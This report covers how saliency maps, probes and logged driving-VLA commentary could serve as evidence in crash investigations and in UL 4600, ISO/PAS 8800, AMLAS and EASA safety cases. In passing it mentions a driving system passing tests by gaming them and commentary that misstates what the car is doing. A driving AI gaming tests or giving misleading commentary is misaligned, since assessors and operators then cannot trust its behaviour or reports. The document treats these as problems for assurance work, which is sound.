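The investigators could check the explanation by editing the recording. Suppose that in the unedited replay, the driving system first plans to brake 1.2 seconds before impact. With the bicycle removed and the woman left in place, it plans to brake 3.9 seconds before impact, while adding a painted crosswalk or brightening the scene changes almost nothing. These hypothetical results would show that the bicycle delayed the braking, regardless of which explanation had suggested it. The investigators would have to remove the bicycle from the lidar and radar data too, or the system would receive conflicting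 data about whether it was there.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, official investigations of driving systems based their published findings on vehicle data, video and records of what people did. None appears to have relied on a saliency map, a probe or a model's commentary.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicate that the driver had engaged the software but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. A pedal record can establish whether the driver or the software was commanding the acceleration without an explanation of the network's reasoning, though it doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal.

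The NTSB also examined two crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise hands-free system hit stationary vehicles. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. The investigators found that the drivers had relied too much on the system and that the driver monitoring was ineffective. An explanation of the perception software might have helped show why the cars did not respond to the stopped vehicles, but the findings about the drivers did not depend on one.

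Two investigations of Waymo's driverless cars are still open. In Austin in January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Later that month, another Waymo car hit a child who ran out between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the event from a school's surveillance camera and the car's own cameras. Both reports are preliminary and name no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expects the final report on the school buses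 to take 12 to 24 months, so investigators could still use explanations.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, looks for defects across a fleet. After a letter cited 19 incidents, Tanya Topka, director of its Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo about the school buses, including whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, a month before the Austin incident.

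Explanations might help more with NHTSA's inquiry into how the self-driving software in 3.2 million Teslas performs in poor visibility. The agency escalated that inquiry in March 2026, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Saliency maps or probes could suggest which kinds of glare or fog to test, although the experiments with planted cues found that saliency maps are bad at revealing conditions that spread across a whole image.

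### What the car has to record

Most cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking, accelerator and seat-belt data around a crash. American rules standardise what a recorder must store if a car has one, and in December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. This record would help in a case like Katy, but it doesn't include camera images or the state of a neural network.

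UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The storage system records the software version and makes a timestamped entry when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators can use these entries to tell whether the person or the lane-keeping system was driving, but not why the system chose its path.

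No US federal rule requires partial automation systems to record data during crashes. NTSB (2026) lists this gap among the safety issues in the BlueCruise crashes and warns that it leaves critical information "inconsistent and inaccessible" to police, investigators and regulators. Ford's remote data collection, for instance, did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka went further, arguing that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would record continuously, storing sensor data and relevant internal states. The National Physical Laboratory's recommendation, which Omeiza and Kunze cite, also covers storing key data streams from before, during and after an accident. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has provisions for explaining AI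 behaviour after an event.

For a modular system, the relevant internal states are easy to name, such as Uber's classifications. For an end-to-end network, they could be millions of numbers per frame. The car doesn't need to store them all, because investigators can recompute them from the exact inputs, weights and seeds. The inputs take up more space than an event data recorder provides, but not an impractical amount. Eight cameras that each produce ten uncompressed two-megapixel colour images a second generate about 480 megabytes per second, or 14 gigabytes for the last 30 seconds. The car should also save the planned trajectories, because investigators need them to check whether a replay is accurate.

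Saving the data doesn't make it independent of the developer. Uber gave the Tempe investigators their playback, and they could check its record of the car's motion against separate modules built by Volvo. No second module records how a planner chose its action, so investigators would need to run the replay themselves, or at least watch it and choose the edits.

### Whether logged commentary is testimony

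Suppose a driving VLA wrote "road clear, keep speed" two seconds before hitting a pedestrian. If the file is authentic, it proves only that the model generated those words at that time. A logged brake-pressure reading comes from a sensor connected to the brakes, but nothing guarantees a similar connection between the sentence and the planned path.

Commentary also does not work well as testimony. A witness remembers an event and can answer questions about it. If investigators later asked the model why it kept its speed, it would generate new text from the recording and the question, perhaps with different weights, rather than recall its earlier computation.

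How investigators handle testimony is still a useful guide. Uber's operator told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction then, and her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The investigators checked her statement against independent records, and they could check a driving system's commentary the same way.

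Text deserves more weight when the system acts on it. In Austin, the car received the remote worker's "No" as an input and then drove on. Replaying the scene with "Yes" instead could show whether the answer affected what the car did. If a VLA's planner takes the model's own commentary as input, investigators can edit that commentary in the same way to test whether it was a cause.

### Leads and early blame

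Removing one object convincingly from several seconds of camera, radar and lidar data might take days, so a saliency map or probe that moves the actual cause from twentieth to third on the list of objects to test could save weeks. If the map or probe points to the wrong object, removing that object will have no effect in the replay.

People risk settling on the wrong cause if they decide before anyone runs the replay. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that, judging by the video, the collision would have been hard to avoid. The woman becomes visible in that video only about two seconds before impact. Although the recording was genuine, the NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the video suggests, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

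Companies also have a reason to offer their account first. Three days after the Katy crash, Tesla's head of AI posted that the driver had overridden the software (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings later supported his account. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo said that its car had slowed to 6 mph before contact and that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). That comparison may be right, but it leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going slower beside a queue of cars outside a school.

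News coverage can present a sequence of events as a finding of cause. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) appeared two days after a preliminary report that had determined no cause. The remote worker's answer was wrong, but investigators still have to find out why the car needed remote help and why it moved off with the stop arms in view. If a model had also produced the explanation "proceeding, agent confirmed no active signals", human error would look like an even more complete explanation, but investigators would still have both questions to answer.

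Investigators can reduce this risk by preserving the data before anyone computes an explanation, listing rival causes, and testing more than one of them by replay. They also have to look beyond the network, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would not have revealed the human and organizational failures in the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had also left the car without Volvo's emergency braking.

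## How UL 4600 safety cases and their assessors treat explanations

A developer preparing to release a driverless car has to argue for its safety in every scene in its operational design domain (ODD), not just explain one scene as a crash investigator does. UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to make that argument in a safety case. The non-profit standards body Underwriters Laboratories published the standard in April 2020, and Koopman was a principal contributor.

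UL 4600 appears neither to require nor to forbid post-hoc explanations. A developer who submits saliency maps has to defend them like any other evidence, so a lot depends on who checks the defence.

### Clauses and prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists prompt elements, which are topics that engineers might otherwise forget, such as snow or unpaved roads. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that developers need to address only the prompts that matter for their vehicle. The lists are not exhaustive, so developers should also add hazards of their own.

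A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of excluding snow. Snow can still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer has to show in the safety case that the car can stop safely in its lane and that such stops will be rare enough to be acceptable.

The same rule would apply if a saliency map led engineers to discover that their planner depends on painted stripes. They could exclude crossings with worn paint, but would have to explain how the car would avoid a crossing whose paint had worn away since the last map update. UL describes a similar problem with roads left unmarked during repaving.

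UL 4600 does not prescribe a technology, a design process or a level of acceptable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" in terms of the safety case, so the developer must decide what safe means and justify that decision. A developer who relied on saliency maps would likewise have to propose a threshold for how faithful the maps must be, and justify it.

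### What the standard requires of learned components

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes the UL 4600 draft that UL's committee voted on in December 2019. Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the draft cover sensing, perception and machine learning. Under clause 8.4.1, a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must report at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it detects objects that aren't there). The developer may add "other relevant metrics".

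A measurement based on saliency maps could count under this clause only as one of the additional metrics. It could not replace the two error rates, and a developer could satisfy the clause without it.

The error rates may reveal a flaw that the maps don't show. Suppose a planner slows for painted stripes whether or not anyone is crossing, while its maps show high scores on the pedestrian. Slowing at an empty crossing counts as a false positive. If the planner slows at 62% of empty painted crossings and 3% of empty stretches of road, engineers have good reason to suspect the paint without looking at a map. But they will see this only if they test empty crossings and report those results separately.

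An end-to-end planner has no object list from which to count misses and false detections. Its developer could instead count failures to yield and needless slowing. The developer could also report the error rates of a probe trained to detect pedestrians from the planner's internal activations, though these would not show that the planner used what the probe detected.

The vast majority of the 2019 draft is identical to the first edition. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, risks, assessment, sensors and object tracking, among other changes. None of the listed changes concerns explanations. The third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks, and the American National Standards Institute's online store still marked it as the most recent in June 2026. A developer should check the current wording of clause 8.4.1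 because UL has revised other parts of section 8 since the draft.

The scope of the third edition doesn't mention explanation or interpretability. It does cover several weaknesses in evidence that matter for saliency maps:

| Weakness or change within UL 4600's scope | What a developer who relies on saliency maps should show |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including test, validation and training data | The mapped scenes represent dusk crossings in the ODD, including those with worn paint |
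| Imprecise or incomplete simulation models | The planner responds to rendered scenes much as it does to recorded ones |
| Defects in tools and engineering support systems | The software computes the maps correctly, and the method can distinguish sound planners from flawed ones |
| Updates and upgrades | Engineers recomputed the maps after the latest retraining |

These topics apply to all the evidence in the case. Test results also have to come from representative scenes and current software. Saliency maps need further justification because the developer has to show what they measure, whereas a failure to yield on a test track needs little interpretation.

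### Passing a test for the right reason

Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, describes a safety case as an explanation of how and why a vehicle is safe. This differs from a post-hoc explanation of a network's behavior, because it could rest on test results, a backup radar and a low speed limit without any account of why the network chose a particular action.

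*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) credits UL 4600 with principles of "behavioral explainability", but doesn't link the phrase to a particular clause. The paper is about making vehicles predictable, so the phrase may mean only that people can anticipate what the car will do. An engineer can establish that by watching the car, so the phrase is weak evidence that UL 4600 expects saliency maps or commentary.

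However, Koopman has raised the problem that explanations are meant to solve. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), he asks how anyone can know that a vehicle passed a test for the right reason rather than by luck or by gaming the test. He adds that some algorithms are random by design, and that others can fail badly after slight changes to the data, such as those caused by haze or a slightly out-of-focus camera.

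His question justifies including a claim about why the car slows, but it doesn't make saliency maps the best evidence for that claim. A map computed from a clear image might correctly show that the planner responded to the pedestrian, yet the planner might still miss the same person in haze. Repeated runs with small changes to the image would test for luck and brittleness more directly.

### Who judges the evidence

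The development team assesses its own UL 4600 safety case, and an independent assessor also reviews it. In Koopman's 2021 account, the team made the substantive technical judgements, while the assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable. The assessor had to be independent but could work for the developer, and using a third party was optional.

The 2022 edition of UL 4600 gave the independent assessor a more substantive role. This matters for saliency maps because an audit of completeness and traceability could approve maps that are worthless as evidence. Suppose a developer submits 500 maps made with guided backpropagation. The auditor confirms that every map is on file, comes from the current network and is linked to a claim in the safety case. These checks would not show whether the maps depend on the network's learned weights. In one experiment, guided backpropagation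 maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the weights.

Someone therefore has to ask how often a flawed planner would produce equally good maps. If only the development team answers that question, the answer may come from the people who chose the method and expected it to work. An assessor inside the company could get the weights and the simulator more easily than an outside one, but may find it harder to reject a colleague's evidence shortly before a release.

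Outsiders usually can't check how a safety case uses explanations. Koopman explains that UL 4600 does not require developers to show the technical content of a safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. If a company announces that its car conforms to UL 4600, outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the case uses saliency maps or how much of it depends on them.

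### Companies' published safety cases

Companies have adopted the standard to varying degrees. Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks, calls UL 4600 the foundation of its safety case framework, according to UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard. Nat Beuse, who represented Uber's self-driving division on the standard's committee, said that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and "design a vehicle to it", but he valued it because it made developers assemble a structured argument. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also stresses that the standard does not prescribe an overall design process or safety method.

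Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. It divides the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A framework like this shows which claims a company intends to support, but the company does not publish the test reports and analyses, so the framework is weak evidence of whether engineers rely on explanations. They might use saliency maps every day to find faults and never cite them in the safety case, or cite them in an appendix that only the assessor sees.

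*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with a newer international standard for automated driving, and gives the probabilistic behaviour of machine learning as one reason older standards are not enough. But the academic literature is more useful for finding a public example that deals with a model's commentary.

### Commentary in the SimLingo safety case

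*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds part of a safety case for SimLingo, a driving VLA that follows instructions and comments on its driving. The paper presents this as a demonstration of its own method, RAISE, rather than as a UL 4600 case. The case's top claim, limited to the CARLA driving simulator, is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.

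The first step is a hazard analysis that lists five functions for SimLingo: process camera information properly, reach its destination, comment on the current driving scenario, align its "action space" and reject dangerous instructions. The analysis then covers how each function could fail in nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or stopping. It also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction.

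The functions become goals in the safety case, but Yu and colleagues develop the argument in detail only for user instructions. One reusable pattern covers rejecting dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and another covers accepting safe ones. Yu and colleagues describe no evidence for the commentary goal in the text and leave patterns for explainability to future work. The paper therefore shows how a safety case can include commentary as something the system should do, but not how a developer could use it as evidence that the driving is safe.

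The goal as worded also requires very little. Commentary "based on the current driving scenario" has to be grounded in the scene, but it doesn't have to affect the trajectory or even agree with it. A model that wrote "pedestrian crossing ahead" and then accelerated would meet the goal. To support a claim about why the car slows, Yu and colleagues would need a separate goal, with evidence from tests that change the scene and check the text and trajectory together.

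In the final steps of RAISE, the developer takes each goal at the bottom of the argument and looks through the system's documents for suitable evidence. If the documents contain a score for how closely the system's commentary matches reference descriptions, the developer may attach it to a goal and regard the goal as supported, although the score measures only the quality of the text. Yu and colleagues encourage analysts to fix deficits they find in the patterns, but the algorithm has no separate step for seeking evidence against a goal.

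Commentary could also create hazards. Suppose the text reads "stopping for pedestrian" while the car keeps moving. The error may do no physical harm if only a passenger reads it, but it becomes dangerous if it leads a remote operator not to intervene. Yu and colleagues write that such text helps passengers understand the car and feel safer, which makes misleading text a more serious problem.

Under UL 4600, a developer cannot argue that a passenger or operator who reads alarming commentary will take over in time, because credit for people driving or supervising the car is outside the standard's scope. The developer could make that argument under another standard, but in a UL 4600 case the car has to be safe even if nobody reads the text.

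### A crossing claim with saliency maps attached

The crossing example shows what a competent assessor could do with saliency maps in a UL 4600 case. Suppose a developer submits the following argument for an end-to-end planner. All the figures are invented.

- Claim 1: at dusk, the car yields to pedestrians at marked crossings in its ODD.
  - Claim 1.1: its error rates are acceptable. Evidence: it failed to yield in 4 of 2,000 encounters and slowed needlessly at 80 of 2,000 empty crossings.
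  - Claim 1.2: it slows because of the pedestrian, and will therefore also yield where the paint is worn. Evidence: in 450 of 500 scenes, the highest saliency scores fell on the pedestrian.
  - Claim 1.3: the saliency method is good enough for this purpose. Evidence: the maps looked wrong for all 29 planners that engineers had trained to slow for stripes alone.
  - Claim 1.4: the argument will remain valid after release. Evidence: a plan to recompute the maps after each update.

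This is a better case than one that contains only maps. The low rate of needless slowing suggests that the planner doesn't slow for stripes alone, and the developer has tested the saliency method on flawed planners. The assessor should still raise at least these defeaters:

- **The test encounters may not include worn paint.** If all 2,000 took place at freshly painted crossings, claim 1.1 covers only those. The developer should report the results by paint condition.
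- **The developer may have selected the maps.** The assessor should ask which methods, settings and scenes the team tried, and recompute a sample from scenes that the assessor has chosen.
- **The other 50 maps need an explanation.** If they are faithful, something other than the pedestrian had the most influence in a tenth of the scenes. If they are not, the method was wrong in those scenes and may also be wrong in some of the 450 that look right.
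- **The planner may need both the pedestrian and the stripes.** Such a planner would yield at painted crossings, ignore most empty ones and produce maps with high scores on the pedestrian. The 29 flawed planners don't rule this out, because they slowed for stripes alone.
- **The planner may respond to the pedestrian too late.** Even perfect evidence for claim 1.2 would not show that the car has enough distance to stop.
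- **The crossings may change.** Recomputing maps after each software update will not reveal that paint across the city is wearing away.

The developer can test the defeater about needing both cues by removing the painted stripes from 300 recorded scenes, leaving the pedestrian in place and rerunning the planner. Suppose the car fails to slow in 45 of them (15%). If the edited images are realistic, claim 1.2 is false as written. The maps may still be correct, since the pedestrian did influence the planner, but the developer was wrong to infer that the pedestrian would be enough without the stripes.

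The developer could retrain the planner, exclude worn crossings from the ODD or count the extra failures in the car's total risk. Adding up the risks of the whole vehicle in this way is among the prompt elements that UL 4600 marks as "highly recommended", according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. If the fleet expects ten million dusk encounters with pedestrians at crossings each year, and 1% of them involve worn paint, the planner would fail to slow about

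10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 15,000

times a year. Most of these failures might not end in a collision, but the developer would have to estimate how many would. The 15% comes from reruns and the 1% from a survey of the roads. The saliency maps supply neither figure, although a high score on the stripes in some of the 50 odd maps might have prompted the engineers to run the test sooner.

The assumption about worn paint also needs checking after release. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes attaching safety performance indicators to parts of a safety case, an approach already present in UL 4600. These indicators measure whether a claim or assumption still holds in use. Here, the developer could track the share of encounters at worn crossings. If 90 of the fleet's first 3,000 encounters are at worn crossings, the share is 3% rather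 than the assumed 1%, and the expected number of failures rises to 45,000 a year.

A second indicator could compare how often the car brakes late at worn crossings and at freshly painted ones. If it braked late in 12 of 400 encounters at worn crossings (3%) and 40 of 8,000 at freshly painted ones (0.5%), the developer would have to reopen the claim, even if every new saliency map still had its highest scores on the pedestrian.

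## What ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and EASA guidance ask for

UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle and leaves the developer to decide how to assure the neural networks inside it. Three other sets of guidance cover that problem in more detail: ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, AMLAS for learned components in any autonomous system, and European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for machine learning in aviation. A car developer has no general legal duty to follow any of them.

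### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and already lists it for revision. Compliance is voluntary, although a carmaker could require it in a supplier's contract.

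According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 takes a general approach because AI has too many uses in cars, and the technology changes too quickly, for ISO to write detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project. Clause 8 covers this argument, including its context, its categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result.

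Other clauses set out what the evidence has to establish. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of these requirements in a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Three of them matter most for explanations:

- The developer must test every AI component that can run by itself, and then test the integrated AI system.
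- Each test case for a component must have pass and fail criteria.
- Verification must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functionality or properties.

Explanations fit most naturally under the last requirement, because a planner that slows for painted stripes instead of pedestrians has an unintended property. But a developer who used saliency maps as a test would have to define what counts as a failing map. "The high scores should mostly fall on the pedestrian" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same map passes.

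### Explainability as a property, a design measure and an analysis technique

ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, except where that would conflict with safety terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability, roughly, as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A plausible but unfaithful map would not meet this definition, because the factors it shows are not the ones that influenced the result. However, the definition includes no test of whether a map is faithful. ISO/PAS 8800's safety-related properties are only a subset of the general properties in ISO/IEC 22989, so the definition doesn't make explainability a safety requirement.

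An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific. Its Annex G lists "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features" among the training safety measures, alongside tuning, robust learning and data augmentation. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements, and the entry on saliency maps is about a page long at most. The published edition still has an Annex G on architectural and development measures, but its table of contents doesn't name the individual measures, so developers would need to check whether the entry is still there.

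The position of saliency maps in the draft suggests that the committee saw them mainly as a way to improve a network during development. The headings in the clause on verification and validation cover component testing, integration, virtual and physical testing, and safety validation, and none mentions explanations.

Explanations could also help with the safety analysis in clause 13, where engineers look for insufficiencies in the AI system. Grouping missed pedestrians by their maps and then testing the suspected trigger would fit under that clause's heading "safety analysis based on the results of testing". ISO leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to other standards, including ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard.

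A developer who still wants to use the maps as evidence can use assurance claim points, which appear in the draft's example argument. Each one marks an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence for which the developer gives separate reasons for confidence. In the crossing example, one claim point could cover the maps themselves, supported by a trial in which at most 10% of flawed planners produced maps that looked right. A second could cover the inference from the mapped scenes to untested crossings. An assessor could then reject the inference without disputing the trial.

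ISO also has a specification for driverless cars, ISO/TS 5083 (2025). Its guidance on AI, in Annex B, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems.

### BSI's stop-sign detector

The BSI example shows what an argument under ISO/PAS 8800 can look like in practice. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, takes a network that finds traffic signs in camera images and concentrates on stop signs. Analysis of the vehicle produces three safety requirements:

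- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign where none exists in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins turns these into a requirement that engineers can measure on images. The network's mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, must be at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

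The developer also has to justify the 0.90, because a composite score doesn't show by itself that the network meets all three original requirements. To help justify it, engineers can calculate distances from the video and check whether a box placed badly enough to break the 1.2-metre limit also fails on the score. Saliency maps are harder to use as evidence because they need a similar justification, and nobody has a comparable calculation for turning a saliency score into a probability of braking.

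The rest of the argument relies on checks of the data, a log of design decisions, tests on images from people outside the development team, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has some property. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 until simulated haze reaches a level of 0.5. The written example uses no saliency map, probe or other explanation method.

That omission is weak evidence about ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins points out that the example doesn't cover every requirement. A traffic-sign detector also needs explanations less than most driving networks do, because engineers can compare each of its outputs with a labelled sign, whereas an end-to-end planner has no single correct trajectory to compare against.

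Even so, the example leaves a gap that explanations might help to fill. The ranges of weather, light and damage make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images, or about 30 per combination if spread evenly. With 43 classes of sign, that is less than one image of each class per combination. Some combinations never occur on real roads, and Hawkins adds synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce, but the developer still has to extrapolate from sparse data.

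The network could also pass the tests for the wrong reason. If it has learned to rely partly on the white stop line, it would do well on images with half the sign hidden, because the line is still visible. Saliency maps with high scores on the line might alert engineers to this. So might a test for false detections at traffic lights, which have stop lines but often no stop sign. The test produces a failure rate that the developer can use directly.

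### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, so it is no surprise that the BSI example closely follows it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The developer works out which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
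2. **Requirements.** The developer translates these into measurable requirements for the model, which must include performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** The team specifies and collects separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** The team trains candidate models, selects one and records the reasons.
5. **Verification.** People with enough independence from the development team check the model against every safety requirement.
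6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system, test it there and arrange to monitor it in use.

At the end of each stage, the developer completes an argument pattern, which is a template with blanks for the details of the system. Together, the completed patterns form a safety case for the component. AMLAS is free guidance, so its requirements, though worded with "shall", bind only those who choose to follow it. It was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on traditional components rather than large language models. A driving VLA is therefore outside AMLAS's main focus.

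Interpretability first comes up in the second stage of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues call it a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a system. A developer should make it a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to a safety outcome. For example, a remote operator deciding whether a stopped car may proceed might need to understand why it stopped, whereas a passenger who is merely curious would not justify a safety requirement. The pattern for this stage includes developed branches for performance and robustness. It also allows for an interpretability branch, which the developer would have to write.

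In the learning stage, interpretability is a reason for choosing one kind of model over another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that decision trees may suit some medical problems better than neural networks, because clinicians can follow them when the data has few dimensions. Their example for a camera-based perception system is a deep neural network. If saliency maps lead the team to reject a candidate model, the log of design decisions would be a sensible place to record this, provided that it also records the test that confirmed the problem.

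### Experts who judge whether an explanation is clear

AMLAS gives advice on checking an explanation only in its verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues say that verifying a property such as interpretability may require putting the component into its application and having experts evaluate the explanations it generates. Their example, which Ward and Habli also use, is the DeepMind eye-disease system. Clinicians could check that its tissue maps are clear enough to interpret by looking at them without seeing the diagnosis.

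This is a good test of whether people can read the map, and it suits the eye system because that system bases its diagnosis on the map. For a saliency map of a crossing, the same test would show only that the map is plausible.

A developer could fix this by adding a requirement that the explanations be faithful. In the crossing example, the requirement might be that in at least 90% of test scenes, the object with the highest total saliency score is also the one whose removal changes the planned distance most. The engineers would check this by removing objects and rerunning the system, and would ask experts only whether the maps are readable.

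Explanations can also help an assessor find gaps in test data under AMLAS. The 2025 version, by Paterson and colleagues, includes a claim that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of each safety requirement. If explanation maps suggest that a planner depends on painted stripes, and every test crossing had fresh paint, an assessor has grounds to doubt that claim. This holds even if the maps are wrong, because the data still includes no crossings without fresh paint.

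Post-hoc explanations could also have a role in deployment, where the 2021 guidance requires the system to monitor the model's internal states as well as its outputs to identify erroneous behaviour. A probe could do some of this monitoring. If it detected a pedestrian in the planner's features while the planned speed stayed the same, the car could save the scene for engineers to examine. Using the probe to trigger braking would be a much bigger step, since the developer would need to know how often it raises false alarms and misses real pedestrians.

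### York's guidance on interpretability

Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a separate page from the same York programme, covers only interpretability and organises it around what needs explaining, when and to whom. The things to explain range from the learning algorithm and the model's overall logic to individual decisions and the meaning of the model's internal parameters.

Ward writes that developers generally need explanations of the whole model, so that they can predict when it will behave badly. End users need explanations of single decisions, as do investigators trying to find out why the system acted as it did after an accident. During development, explanations can expose gaps in the data, inform the choice of model and help engineers find the causes of flaws during verification.

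Ward's list of benefits is optimistic in places. It includes the benefit a developer would most want from an explanation, assurance that a system will behave safely in new environments, but the experiments support this one least. Ward also accepts an approximate model as an explanation without saying how close the approximation has to be. Ward and Habli's pattern at least requires the developer to argue that the method is suitably faithful. A developer who uses the web guidance to decide which explanations to produce would therefore still need the pattern, and experiments to support the argument it requires.

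### EASA's division between engineers and pilots

EASA certifies aircraft in the European Union. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* gave applicants early notice of what it might expect from systems that assist a person. Issue 2 of the concept paper followed in March 2024. AIN (2024) reported that it extended the guidance to Level 2, where people and AI systems work as a team, and that EASA wants humans to stay involved and provide oversight. Neither paper is binding. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

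In the first paper, EASA divided explainability into two kinds. "Development & post-ops" explainability is for the people who build, approve, maintain or investigate a system, while operational explainability is for its users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. In Issue 2, EASA places the development kind under AI assurance, next to "learning assurance", which covers data, training and verification. It places the operational kind with human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

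The objectives for engineers and investigators are mostly about planning. The applicant should identify who needs explanations, describe what each group needs and document the methods for providing it. The system should also record the data investigators would need to explain its behaviour after a flight.

The objectives for pilots and other users concern whether they can act on the explanation. It should be clear, have a level of detail that suits the task and the user's expertise, and arrive when the user has time for it. The applicant should also ensure that the explanation is valid. That goes further than York's guidance, but it leaves the applicant to work out how to demonstrate validity.

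None of this applies to cars, but the division would be useful for driving VLAs, because their developers promote the same commentary to passengers and to safety engineers. Each use needs its own test, and passing one is not evidence of passing the other. A driver using hands-free assistance, for example, needs the sentence "slowing down, pedestrian about to cross" to help in time. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres in the two seconds that reading it might take, so a warning tone would probably be better. For an assessor, reading speed is irrelevant, and the developer has to show by changing the scene that the pedestrian affected the planned path.

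The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots train on their aircraft and can learn what its explanations mean, while a passenger may be using a robotaxi for the first time. EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 also assumes that a person is working with the system. A driverless car has nobody in that role except, at times, a remote operator, so most of the operational half of the guidance does not apply and developers have to rely more on the assurance half.

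The requirement to record data transfers most easily, because investigators of a car crash also need stored data for a replay.

### Explanations alongside test evidence

The documents differ in whom they expect to use an explanation, and they give little help in deciding whether it is good enough:

| | Status | Role of explanations | Intended audience | Check on their quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
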